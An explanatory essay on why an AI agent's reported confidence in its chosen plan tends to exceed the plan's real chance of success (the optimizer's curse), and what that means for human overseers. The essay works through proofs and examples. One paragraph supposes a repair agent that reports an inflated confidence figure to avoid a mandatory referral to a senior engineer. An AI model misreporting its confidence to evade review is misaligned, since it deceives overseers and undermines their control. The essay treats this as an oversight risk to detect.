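# Why an AI agent's confidence in its chosen plan runs too high, and what that does to human oversight

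## What a confidence report is and how an agent arrives at it

A confidence report is an AI agent's statement to a human of its proposed plan's chance of success or expected value. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by running commands, reading the output and choosing its next action. The human, called the overseer, decides whether the plan goes ahead based partly on that number.

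When an agent compares several plans and proposes the one it rates highest, that rating tends to exceed what the plan delivers, even if the agent's ratings are neither too high nor too low on average. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to exceed the true value of its option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for executives who act on their analysts' forecasts.

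### A repair agent and its ten plans

Suppose a company's online service has begun to fail. A software agent has permission to investigate, but not to change anything until a person agrees. It reads the logs and drafts ten candidate plans, including a restart, a return to the previous release and an increase in memory. For each plan, it makes a raw estimate of the chance that the plan would restore the service. It then proposes the plan with the highest raw estimate. The engineer on call, who acts as overseer, reads a description of that plan and one line under it: "77 percent likely to work". The other nine plans and their estimates stay in the agent's working notes.

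Much of this already exists. Microsoft documents an agent for its Azure cloud that diagnoses a failing service, proposes one fix and, in its Review mode, waits for an engineer to press Approve or Deny. In the documentation's example, the agent finds memory at 94 percent in the middle of the night and recommends a restart, citing the upward trend, the absence of recent deployments and a past incident that a restart resolved. The message contains no probability, but Google's engineers do ask their agents for one, or something close to it. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google keeps its services running, requires agents to log the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence level. At the middle level of autonomy in the paper's scheme, a person must approve any plan before the agent carries it out.

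The ten plans are the more idealised part of the illustration. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for repair agents, describes a recurring failure in which the agent settles on the first anomaly it finds and submits a diagnosis too early. In one scenario, neither of the two agents tested, Stratus and Claude Code, ever inspected the component at fault. The optimizer's curse arises only when an agent chooses among several options, as a careful engineer would want it to, so it doesn't affect an agent that drafts a single plan.

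### What the number refers to

"Likely to work" could mean that the alert will clear, that the service will stay healthy through the next busy period, or that the agent has removed the underlying cause. In Microsoft's example, the agent declares the incident resolved once memory has dropped to 42 percent after the restart, but a service with a slow memory leak would also pass that check for a while. If the overseer and the agent have different outcomes in mind, they can interpret 77 percent differently without either making a mistake.

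The number may also be an expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its chance and adds up the results. A plan that will probably restore the service but might lose customer data has a high chance of success but may have a poor expected value. If we score success as 1 and failure as 0, the expected value equals the chance of success, so an argument about overestimated values, such as Smith and Winkler's, also applies to overestimated chances.

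A confidence report also depends on when the agent makes the estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define confidence as the probability that an agent succeeds on a task given the information available at that moment, and they ask for it before, during and after the work. In their opening example, a coding agent has to fix a software error. The estimate is 72 percent before anyone has written code, 78 percent midway, and 92 percent with the finished patch in view, but the patch fails. The three estimates concern the same task but rest on different evidence, so a report is hard to interpret without knowing when the estimate was made. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also distinguish in-advance from after-the-fact confidence, and note that researchers have studied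 the in-advance kind much less. The repair agent's 77 percent is an in-advance estimate, since nobody has yet carried out the plan.

On a long task, an agent's confidence can also mean two different things: confidence that its next step is correct, or confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026) argues in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that confidence at each step should approximate the probability of eventual success, given everything that has happened so far. Many different actions may be acceptable at any given step, so "correct" has no clear meaning there, whereas the final outcome is a plain yes or no. An overseer who must approve a repair also wants the probability of eventual success, because a correct restart command can still leave the service broken.

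### How an agent produces the number

The simplest way to get a confidence report is to ask the model for one. The model writes a number in its answer, as it would write any other text, and the surrounding software extracts it. In Hathidara's set-up, the agent adds an integer from 0 to 100 to every action it takes, and the software substitutes a neutral 50 if the integer is missing or malformed.

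A figure produced this way may not be an estimate of success at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer quiz questions and state their confidence, then asked them whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The stated confidence predicted that decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran rescaled them, the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the answer options predicted both about equally well. Quiz answers are very different from repair plans, but the result suggests that a stated 77 percent may partly express the agent's commitment to its plan.

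A test score is a more concrete source of confidence. The repair agent could try each plan on simulated copies of the failure. If the winning plan restores the service in 77 of 100 runs, the agent reports 77 percent. Agents that rewrite their own prompts or programs already work this way, keeping the version that scores best on a set of test items. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the measured gain of any one candidate is unbiased as long as the test items are fresh. But the test set is finite, so its items may happen to suit a particular candidate.

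Finally, developers can train an evaluator on past outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents a calibrator that learns to estimate success from the record of everything the agent did, while other methods look only at the final output. Hathidara trains the acting model itself. After each attempt, the model receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

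All of these methods leave some error in the estimate. A model may misread a log, a simulation may omit an important dependency, and an evaluator may never have seen a failure of this type.

### Estimation error, bias and calibration

The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. A one-off repair will either work or not, so "true value" needs a definition here. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, takes it to be the value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The agent has a few minutes and incomplete logs, so its estimate will be somewhat too high or too low.

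Errors come in two sorts, random error and bias. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, illustrates the difference with archery. An archer with an unsteady hand scatters arrows all around the bullseye, which is random error, or noise. An archer whose sights are off may group the arrows tightly but to one side, which is bias, an average error that doesn't cancel out however many arrows the archer shoots. An unbiased estimator can still be badly wrong on any single plan, as long as its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

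Calibration is easier to check because it compares estimates with outcomes. An evaluator can take all the plans that an agent gave a 70 percent chance of success and count how many succeeded. If the estimates are calibrated, about 70 in 100 did. The table below illustrates this with two invented agents that each gave the same estimates to 300 plans.

| Estimate given to the plan | Number of plans | Successes, calibrated agent | Successes, overconfident agent |
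|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| 70 percent | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 90 | 65 |

Researchers usually condense such a table into one number. Expected calibration error is the absolute gap between the estimate and the success rate in each row, averaged over the plans. It is zero for the calibrated agent and 20 percentage points for the other. Overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size produce the same error, so measuring overconfidence requires keeping the sign of the gap. The Brier score, also common, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

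Even perfectly calibrated confidence reports can be no help in choosing between plans. An agent whose plans succeed 70 percent of the time in the long run would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70 percent confidence in every plan.

Which plans go into the table also matters. The table above includes every candidate plan, whether or not the agent proposed it. An agent that passes this test is calibrated across options. In the repair case, each incident adds ten plans to the table, but the overseer sees only the one the agent proposes. She needs 77 percent of the *proposed* plans reported at 77 percent to succeed. An agent that passes this second test is calibrated on chosen plans.

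### Where excess confidence comes from

On average, an agent's report exceeds the truth, and the selection gap is the part of that excess that arises because the agent chose the plan for its high estimate. In an example posted by one of Muehlhauser's readers, nine boxes each hold 45 gold coins. Each box's label shows the true number plus one random roll minus another, so a label is as likely to be too high as too low. In the reader's draw, the labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the box with the highest label expects 60 coins and finds 45, because that label had the largest upward error of the nine.

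Unlike the coin boxes, repair plans differ in real merit, so the repair agent's top estimate reflects quality as well as luck. But on average, luck still raises that estimate. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation about agents that improve software by trial and error and keep the version with the best observed score. In loops that used just 16 test items for selection, Hu and Tang measured final scores 13 to 20 points above accuracy on unseen items.

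Baseline overconfidence is the average amount by which an agent's estimates exceed the truth on plans that nobody picked for their estimates. It corresponds to the archer's crooked sights. The coding agent that was 92 percent confident in a patch that failed is an example. Kaddour and colleagues looked at one patch per task and did not choose among patches by estimate, yet one model's reviews put the chance of success at 73 percent on average, when only 35 percent of the patches worked. An agent like that would be overconfident even if it only ever drafted one plan.

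An agent deliberately misreports its confidence when it tells the overseer a different figure from the one it estimated. Suppose the repair agent must refer any plan below a certain confidence to a senior engineer, and its raw estimate is below that level, but it reports 77 percent to avoid the referral. A log of raw estimates, such as the one Google's engineers call for, could expose this. The log would not reveal a selection gap, because the log and the report would both show 77 percent.

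The agent's confidence may also rise after it has committed itself. In a repair example from *SREGym*, an agent came across the command that had caused the failure several times but kept to its earlier explanation, a memory problem. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of commitment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked again with no new information, either showing or hiding its earlier answer. The model's confidence in its original choice exceeded an ideal reasoner's by an average of 0.210 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was shown, compared with 0.001 when it was hidden. Hiding the earlier choice would not reduce a selection gap, which is already there when the agent compares its estimates, before it has committed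 to anything.

A little notation keeps these sources apart. For the proposed plan, let p be its true chance of success, e the agent's raw estimate and r the report that reaches the overseer. Then

r − p = (r − e) + (e − p).

If e is the estimate the agent used to choose its plan, then r − e includes both misreporting and any rise in confidence after the agent commits. Averaged over many incidents, e − p equals baseline overconfidence plus the selection gap.

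Suppose that the repair agent is sincere, meaning that r equals e, so it reports the same number it used to compare the plans. Suppose too that it has no baseline overconfidence, so that in every incident its errors over all ten plans average out to zero. Three of the four sources are then absent, but over many nights the proposed repairs will still work less often than the agent predicted. Although the ten estimates are fair as a group, picking the largest is enough to make the reported number too high on average. An overseer who doesn't know this might reasonably think that a report of 77 percent is as likely to be too low as too high.

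## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The repair agent reports 77 percent because that is the largest of its ten estimates. Smith and Winkler proved that the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. Their proof assumes only that each estimate is right on average given the true value of its option. That is, if the agent assessed the same plan many times, making fresh errors each time, its estimates would average out to the plan's true chance of success.

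Smith and Winkler named the effect but credited others with noticing it. In finance, *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (Brown, 1974) describes it in companies' investment projects. Companies reject projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the projects they adopt look over-optimistic as a group. In management research, Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between an outcome and its estimate "postdecision surprise".

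### The proof

Hold the true chances of the ten plans fixed, and imagine that the agent estimates all ten over and over, with new errors in every round. Let b be the plan that is truly best, and let c be whichever plan gets the highest estimate in a given round. Then b never changes, but c may differ from one round to the next. Averaged over the rounds:

estimate of c ≥ estimate of b, because c has the highest estimate in every round;

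estimate of b = true chance of b, because each estimate is right on average;

true chance of b ≥ true chance of c, because no plan is better than the best one.

So the average estimate of the chosen plan is at least as high as its average true chance. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives essentially the same proof. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, to be equally large for every plan or to be independent of one another. The agent's estimate is too high on average unless it always picks the best plan, or one tied with it.

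The bias comes from picking whichever estimate is highest. If the engineer always asked about the restart, whatever the other estimates were, the estimate she heard would be right on average.

### Three options and a correction

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, all of that is error, and the expected disappointment is 85 percent of the standard deviation of the estimates.

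With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average of two fair estimates is fair, but the distance is never negative, so adding half of it makes the higher estimate too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. This disappointment grows to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is around 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Each additional option adds less than the one before.

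If ten plans are equally good and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the highest estimate is too low only if all ten are. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because then the estimates differ only by luck. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it will usually get the highest estimate because it is better. Smith and Winkler tested this by setting the three true values a fixed distance apart, but an error in their simulation made the published figures far too small, and they issued a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The table gives some of the original and corrected figures, in standard deviations of the estimates.

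| Distance between neighbouring true values | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50 percent |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73 percent |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92 percent |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98 percent |

The correction matters because real differences between plans reduce the problem less than the printed figures suggest. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best option almost three times in four but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, more than twice the printed figure. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce the old numbers.

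In these examples every estimate is equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, picking the highest can also lead to a worse choice. The coin boxes in the discussion below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* included a tenth box, labelled 50, whose label had almost no error. It was a better choice than the box labelled 60. A repair agent faces the same risk if it compares a routine restart, which it can assess well, with an unusual fix that it can hardly assess. The unusual fix is more likely to get a very high estimate by luck.

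### A formula for the gap

The size of the selection gap depends on how much the plans really differ, how large the errors are and how many plans the agent compares. Suppose that the true chances of the candidate plans follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose too that the errors are normal and independent, with mean zero and standard deviation d. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(s² + d²). Let M(n) be the average maximum of n standard normal numbers, which is the 0.85 for three options and the 1.54 for ten. Then the highest of n estimates averages

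m + √(s² + d²) × M(n).

Part of the winner's lead over the mean is real. True differences account for a fraction s²/(s² + d²) of the variance in the estimates and, for normal quantities, the same fraction of any estimate's distance from the mean is real on average. The remaining fraction, d²/(s² + d²), is error. Multiplying the winner's average lead by this second fraction gives

selection gap = d² / √(s² + d²) × M(n),

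or the error variance, divided by the standard deviation of the estimates, times the average maximum of n standard normals. Hu and Tang derive the same result for self-improvement loops and relate it to the breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will reappear in the offspring.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the repair agent's candidate plans have true chances of success that average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the agent's errors in estimating them also have a standard deviation of 8 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(64 + 64), or 11.3 points. With ten plans, the gap is 64 / 11.3 × 1.54, or 8.7 points.

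| Plans compared | Average report | Average true chance of the chosen plan | Selection gap | Average true chance of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 8.7 | 72.3 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 14.2 | 80.1 |

The agent's estimate of 77 percent is typical when it picks the highest of ten estimates, but a plan chosen this way works a little less than 69 percent of the time. The same row also shows the three steps of the proof. The winning estimate averages 77.4 percent, which is 5.1 points above the truly best plan's average success rate of 72.3 percent. That rate is 3.6 points above the chosen plan's, which makes the total gap 8.7 points.

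The agent was right to compare ten plans. If it had drafted only one, its report would have been accurate, but the repair would have worked just 60 percent of the time. Comparing more plans finds better ones but also increases the overestimate. Going from ten plans to a hundred raises the true chance of success by 5.5 points, to 74.2 percent, and the reported chance by 11 points, to 88.4 percent.

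More accurate estimates help a great deal. If the standard deviation of the errors fell from 8 points to 4, the gap for ten plans would drop from 8.7 points to 2.8, and the chosen plan would be better, at 71 percent. The number of plans matters less, because M(n) grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten plans to 2.51 for a hundred. For very large n it is close to √(2 ln n), but Hu and Tang caution against using that approximation for a few plans. For four plans, it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03.

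The normal distribution is an approximation, since a chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. With these numbers the problem is minor, because a search over a hundred plans would produce an estimate above 100 percent only about 2 percent of the time. The shape of the distribution can matter more when a few candidates are disastrous. Hu and Tang found disastrous candidates among the instructions that models rewrote in their experiments, and in those cases the normal formula made the winner's lead look more reliable than it was.

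An agent could avoid overestimating its chosen plan by shrinking each estimate towards the mean before comparing plans. Choosing the highest estimate doesn't create this bias when each estimate has already been adjusted for its own noise.

### Errors that all plans share

The errors so far have been independent, but in practice an agent's estimates for one incident will often go wrong together. If the repair agent misreads a log and thinks the fault is simpler than it is, it will overrate most of its plans, including the restart and the return to the previous release.

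An error that raises all ten estimates by the same amount doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the higher one overstates the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average bias is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, the bias is larger than with independent errors, because one estimate is always too high. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be positively correlated usually. For example, the estimates for different strategies for developing an oil field may all depend on a single estimate of how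 much oil is in the ground.

To adapt the formula, put only the plan's own error into it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that half of the repair agent's error variance is common to all ten plans. The variance of 64 then splits into a shared 32 and an individual 32, and the gap is

32 / √(64 + 32) × 1.54 = 5.0 points,

down from 8.7. The choice also improves, because less of the noise affects the ranking. On average, the agent reports 75.1 percent for a plan with a true chance of 70.1 percent.

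An even split is realistic for at least one kind of system. In Hu and Tang's experiments, all the candidates in a round were rewrites of one instruction, and the system compared each with the current version on the same test items. The individual part made up 44 to 60 percent of the error variance.

The shared part of the error remains in the report. In the illustration it has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the engineer will sometimes hear a number that is 5 or 10 points too high for reasons unrelated to selection. Over many incidents these errors cancel out if they are as often negative as positive, but if they are usually positive, they amount to baseline overconfidence.

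Some errors affect several plans but not all. Suppose four of the ten plans assume a memory leak and the other six assume a faulty release. If the agent overrates the evidence for a memory leak, it raises its estimates for those four plans and is more likely to choose one of them. Because the error influences the choice, it contributes to the selection gap even though four plans share it.

### Selection inside deliberation

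An agent may compare many more possibilities than its log lists. Suppose the repair agent produces each of its ten plans by sketching ten variants and keeping the one with the highest estimate. If the variants differ from one another as much as separate plans do, the agent has searched a hundred plans, and the last row of the table applies. The average report is then 88.4 percent, although the log lists only ten plans.

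Planning several steps ahead involves many such comparisons. The repair agent might not know whether it is dealing with a memory leak or a faulty release, and might plan to find out first and then choose the better of two fixes. To value the whole plan, it estimates both fixes for each possible fault, takes the higher estimate each time, and averages over the faults. Andrew Gelman, a statistician writing in 2026 about Smith and Winkler's result, explains that this procedure systematically overestimates the value of a decision tree. The errors at different branches don't cancel out, because the procedure takes the higher estimate at every branch. With two equally good fixes at each branch and errors of 8 points, the overestimate is about 4.5 points per branch, and averaging over more branches doesn't reduce it. Gelman adds that the choices themselves may be good even though the estimate of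 the total is wrong.

The problem has a long history in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An algorithm called Q-learning estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. After taking an action, it updates that action's estimate using the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action available next. That value is the maximum of several uncertain estimates, and it becomes an input to the following update.

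*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) calculates the size of this overestimate for one step. If n actions are equally good and each estimate has an error spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). For five actions, that is two-thirds of ε. Unlike with normally distributed errors, the overestimate can never exceed ε, however many actions there are, because no single error does. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be large in robot navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and small in games, where few moves are any good.

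Overestimation does damage because it is repeated at each step. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that an agent learning a 60-step path to a goal worth 1, with five actions available at each step, would have to keep its errors below about 0.0094. In a robot simulation, one type of function approximator often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* gives a starker example, in which the Q-learning algorithm learns to play roulette. It can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away without winning or losing anything, which is the best action. After 100,000 rounds of updates, the algorithm valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning rate lowered these values to about $9.60. Van Hasselt's remedy was to choose the next action with one set of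 samples and estimate its value with another.

A language model that reasons in text doesn't normally run Q-learning while it plans, so these figures don't carry over to it. But if it drops lines of thought that look unpromising, develops others that look promising, and bases its final estimate on the same impressions, it has already selected several times before it compares any finished plans, and someone who reads only the final list can't tell how many times.

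### Stopping once a plan looks good

An agent can also select without comparing plans, by drafting one plan and proposing it only if its estimate is high enough. Hu and Tang give a simple case in which a proposed change makes a system slightly worse, by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is right on average. But if the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, it accepts only when the measurement overstates the effect by more than one standard deviation. In those cases, the measurement is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

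The decision to stop gathering evidence has a similar effect, even with a single plan that the agent is certain to propose. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, analyse a test that continues until the first success. If the true success rate is μ, the average of the observed rates is

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ).

For example, a repair plan might work 60 percent of the time. The agent tries it in simulation until a run succeeds, then reports the fraction of runs that worked. In 60 percent of cases the first run succeeds and the agent reports 100 percent. In 24 percent of cases the second run is the first to succeed and the agent reports 50 percent. Across all cases, the agent reports an average of 76.6 percent. In this illustration, the excess over the true rate is larger than the gap from comparing ten plans, and it comes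 entirely from stopping at the first success.

The first-success rule is extreme because it often stops after a single run. But Starr and Woodroofe proved a theorem in 1968, which Shin and colleagues extend, that covers a much broader class of rules. If a tester stops when the running average rises above some limit, the final average is too high on average. The limit can change over time in any way, as long as the tester fixes it in advance and the running average is sure to rise above it eventually.

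A stricter stopping rule reduces the bias. In a standard simplified model, evidence accumulates at a steady average rate, with random fluctuations, and the test ends when the total crosses a line that starts at height b. If the line rises no faster than that rate, the bias of the resulting average is exactly 1/b, so doubling b halves it.

A comparison between two plans can overestimate one and underestimate the other. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that samples two options alternately and ends early if one particular option gets far enough ahead. That option's average came out too high and the other's too low. If a repair agent tests its preferred plan against an alternative until the preferred plan is clearly ahead, it will tend to overestimate the difference between them.

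### When selective testing makes an average too low

Selective testing can also make an average too low. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that when a procedure gives more trials to whichever option has done well so far, the average result for each option after a fixed number of trials is biased downwards, or at best unbiased. An option that is lucky early on gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an option that is unlucky early on gets few further trials, so its average stays low.

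Their smallest example has two options and three trials. The tester tries each option once, then retries the one with the better result, or option 1 if they tie. If both options succeed 60 percent of the time, their formulas give average observed rates of 52.8 percent for option 1 and 55.2 percent for option 2, both below the true rate.

But an agent reports on only the option it proposes, usually the one with the higher average. Across the possible results of the same three trials, the expected value of the higher average is 79.2 percent, while the true rate is 60 percent. The same data can therefore underrate each option and still lead the agent to report too high a rate for the one it proposes.

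A formula from Shin and colleagues explains why the average result of an option fixed beforehand can be biased in either direction. The bias equals minus the covariance between the average and the number of trials, divided by the expected number of trials. When good results attract more trials, high averages go with many trials, so the covariance is positive and the average is too low. When a good result ends the test, high averages go with few trials, so the covariance is negative and the average is too high. Choosing an option because of its results adds a further upward bias.

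These effects can occur together, and their sum may be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues give a way to find the sign for a particular procedure. Their test assigns each option a ratio, which is 1/N if the procedure ends up choosing that option after N trials of it, and zero if it chooses another. If improving one of an option's results, with everything else unchanged, can never lower that option's ratio, the chosen option's average is either unbiased or biased upwards.

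Shin and colleagues applied this test to lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It concentrates its trials on options that look promising or that it has rarely tried, stops when one option has had far more trials than all the others together, and reports that option. Nie and colleagues had shown that after a fixed number of trials, the algorithm's average for every option is biased downward. Shin and colleagues proved that when the algorithm stops by its own rule, the average for the option it reports is biased upward, whatever the options are like and however many there are. They called the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, who are usually interested in the option reported as best.

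Larger differences between the options reduced the disappointment in Smith and Winkler's example, but they increased the bias in Shin and colleagues' simulations of lil'UCB, because the algorithm identified the winner sooner and had fewer trials to average. An agent that stops testing as soon as the answer seems clear can therefore overestimate its choice more when the decision is easy than when it is hard. Shin and colleagues left open whether other algorithms for finding the best option have the same upward bias. A language-model agent that decides informally when it has tested enough is even harder to analyse, because it has no fixed stopping rule to which the proof could apply.

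## Which kinds of calibration survive selection

Developers can test an agent's calibration before anyone relies on it, but whether a good result settles the worry about the repair agent's 77 percent depends on which property they tested. At least four properties are called good calibration, and only one of them rules out a selection gap. In the table, E means an average over many incidents, p is a plan's true chance of success, and e is the agent's raw estimate.

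| Property | What must hold | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased overall | Over all candidate plans, the average estimate equals the average true chance | E[e] = E[p] |
| Unbiased given the truth | Plans with a true chance of 60 percent get estimates that average 60 percent, and so on for every true chance | E[e given p] = p |
| Calibrated across options | Of the plans with an estimate of 60 percent, 60 percent succeed, and so on for every estimate | E[p given e] = e |
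| Correct given all the estimates | Whenever the agent's ten estimates form the same list, each plan succeeds as often as its own estimate on that list | E[pᵢ given e₁, …, e₁₀] = eᵢ |

An agent can be unbiased across all its plans and still be overconfident in the ones it proposes. If it overrates half of its plans by 20 points and underrates the other half by 20, its errors average to zero, but it will mostly propose plans that it has overrated.

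Smith and Winkler assumed that estimates were unbiased given the truth when they proved that the highest estimate is usually too high, so this property doesn't prevent a gap. It is also easy to confuse with being calibrated across options. In the ten-plan example, the estimates are unbiased given the truth, but only about 68.5 percent of the plans that the agent rates at 77 percent succeed, counting both chosen and unchosen plans. True chances near 60 percent are much more common than true chances near 90, so a rating of 77 more often comes from an average plan that the agent overrated than from an excellent plan that it underrated.

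An agent that makes errors cannot have estimates that are both unbiased given the truth and calibrated across options. If the estimates e are unbiased given the true values p, the average of e × p equals the average of p². If they are calibrated across options, the same average equals the average of e². If both hold, the average of (e − p)², which is the average of e² − 2ep + p², is zero, so every estimate is exactly right. A developer who calls an imperfect agent's estimates unbiased in Smith and Winkler's sense therefore implies that they are not calibrated across options, probably without meaning to.

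### Why the whole list of estimates matters

Smith and Winkler proved in a second proposition that the gap disappears if the estimates are correct given everything the chooser has in hand. The proof is short. Take all the incidents in which the agent's ten estimates form one particular list. The agent chooses by looking at the list alone, so it makes the same choice every time, say plan 4. Over these incidents, plan 4 succeeds exactly as often as its estimate implies, so the agent's reports are right on average. The same is true of any other list, and the average over all incidents is just an average of these averages. If c is the chosen plan, then

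E[e_c − p_c] = E[ E[e_c − p_c given e₁, …, e₁₀] ] = E[0] = 0.

We can also restrict the argument to lists in which the chosen plan has an estimate of 77 percent. Reports of 77 percent are then right 77 percent of the time, so the agent is calibrated on chosen plans.

The proof works for any agent whose choice depends only on the estimates, even one that always picks the second highest. The repair agent would break this condition if it chose between candidates with close estimates by picking the one with the fewest commands. If short plans rated at 70 percent also fail more often than long plans with the same rating, its reports will be too high even though its estimates are correct given the list.

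Calibration across options considers each estimate on its own, while the proof needs all ten together. This makes no difference if the plans are independent draws of one kind, meaning that each plan's true chance and estimate are unconnected to those of the others. The other nine estimates then contain no information about plan 4, so its average true chance is the same given the whole list as given its own estimate alone. In that case, an agent that is calibrated across options has no selection gap, however many plans it compares. In the ten-plan example, halving each estimate's distance from 60 percent would remove the gap, turning a rating of 77 into 68.5.

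Repair plans are unlikely to be independent in this way. Almost any sensible plan will fix some faults, while no plan will fix others, so ten plans for the same fault tend to succeed or fail together, and the ratings of nine of them are evidence about the tenth.

The plans may also differ in kind. Among plans rated at 77 percent, restarts might succeed 87 percent of the time and unusual fixes 67 percent, which averages to 77 percent if the two are equally common. But if restarts mostly come up in incidents with several other strong candidates, the agent will often choose a higher-rated plan over a restart rated at 77 percent. Most of the plans it proposes at 77 percent will then be unusual fixes, and its proposals at that rating will succeed less than 77 percent of the time.

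### An agent that passes the usual test

An invented example shows how badly calibration across options can fail. The agent rates every plan at either 90 or 40 percent and faces two kinds of task equally often.

In half of the tasks, either all the plans would succeed or all would fail. In 80 percent of these tasks, every plan gets a rating of 90 and would succeed. In the other 20 percent, every plan gets a rating of 40 and would fail. For a repair agent, these could be familiar faults that it recognises as either easy or hopeless.

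In the other half of the tasks, each plan succeeds half the time whatever its rating. Each rating is independently 90 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise. These tasks could involve faults of a type the agent has never seen.

We can check the calibration by taking one plan from each of 100 tasks. On average, the shared-fate tasks supply 40 plans rated 90, which all succeed, and 10 rated 40, which all fail. The other tasks supply 10 plans rated 90, of which 5 succeed, and 40 rated 40, of which 20 succeed. Both ratings are therefore exactly right, since 45 of the 50 plans rated 90 succeed (90%), as do 20 of the 50 rated 40 (40%).

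If the agent drafts three plans per task and proposes one with the highest rating, then in 1,000 tasks it still proposes a plan rated 90 in 400 of the shared-fate tasks. In the tasks where ratings mean nothing, the chance that at least one of three plans gets a 90 is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent, which adds 244 proposals rated 90. Half of those succeed, so the success rate among all proposals rated 90 is (400 + 122) / 644, or 81 percent. The table gives the results for other numbers of plans.

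| Plans compared | Share of proposals rated 90 | Success rate of proposals rated 90 | Average report | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 65.0 percent | 65 percent |
| 3 | 64 percent | 81 percent | 72.2 percent | 65 percent |
| 10 | 85 percent | 74 percent | 82.3 percent | 65 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent | 72 percent | 85.0 percent | 65 percent |

The last column never changes because all the plans within any one task are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by comparing them. Comparing more plans only makes it more likely that one of them happens to have a 90. With ten plans, the average report is 17 points too high, even though the developers' calibration chart would be perfect no matter how much data they collected.

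The agent had the information to avoid this. In the shared-fate tasks, the ratings always agree, so a mix of 90s and 40s within one task means that its ratings are worthless and every plan has a 50 percent chance. With ten plans, 89 percent of unfamiliar tasks have mixed ratings. An agent that used all ten ratings would report 50 percent whenever they were mixed, almost 100 percent if all were 90s, and about 17 percent if all were 40s. These reports are correct given all the ratings, and they average 65 percent, as they should.

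An agent that rates its plans one at a time never makes this comparison, and the engineer can't make it either, because they see only a single plan marked "90 percent". The numbers in the example are extreme, but the pattern requires only that an agent's ratings are more informative for some tasks than for others and that the agent doesn't adjust for the difference.

### Gains that did not exist

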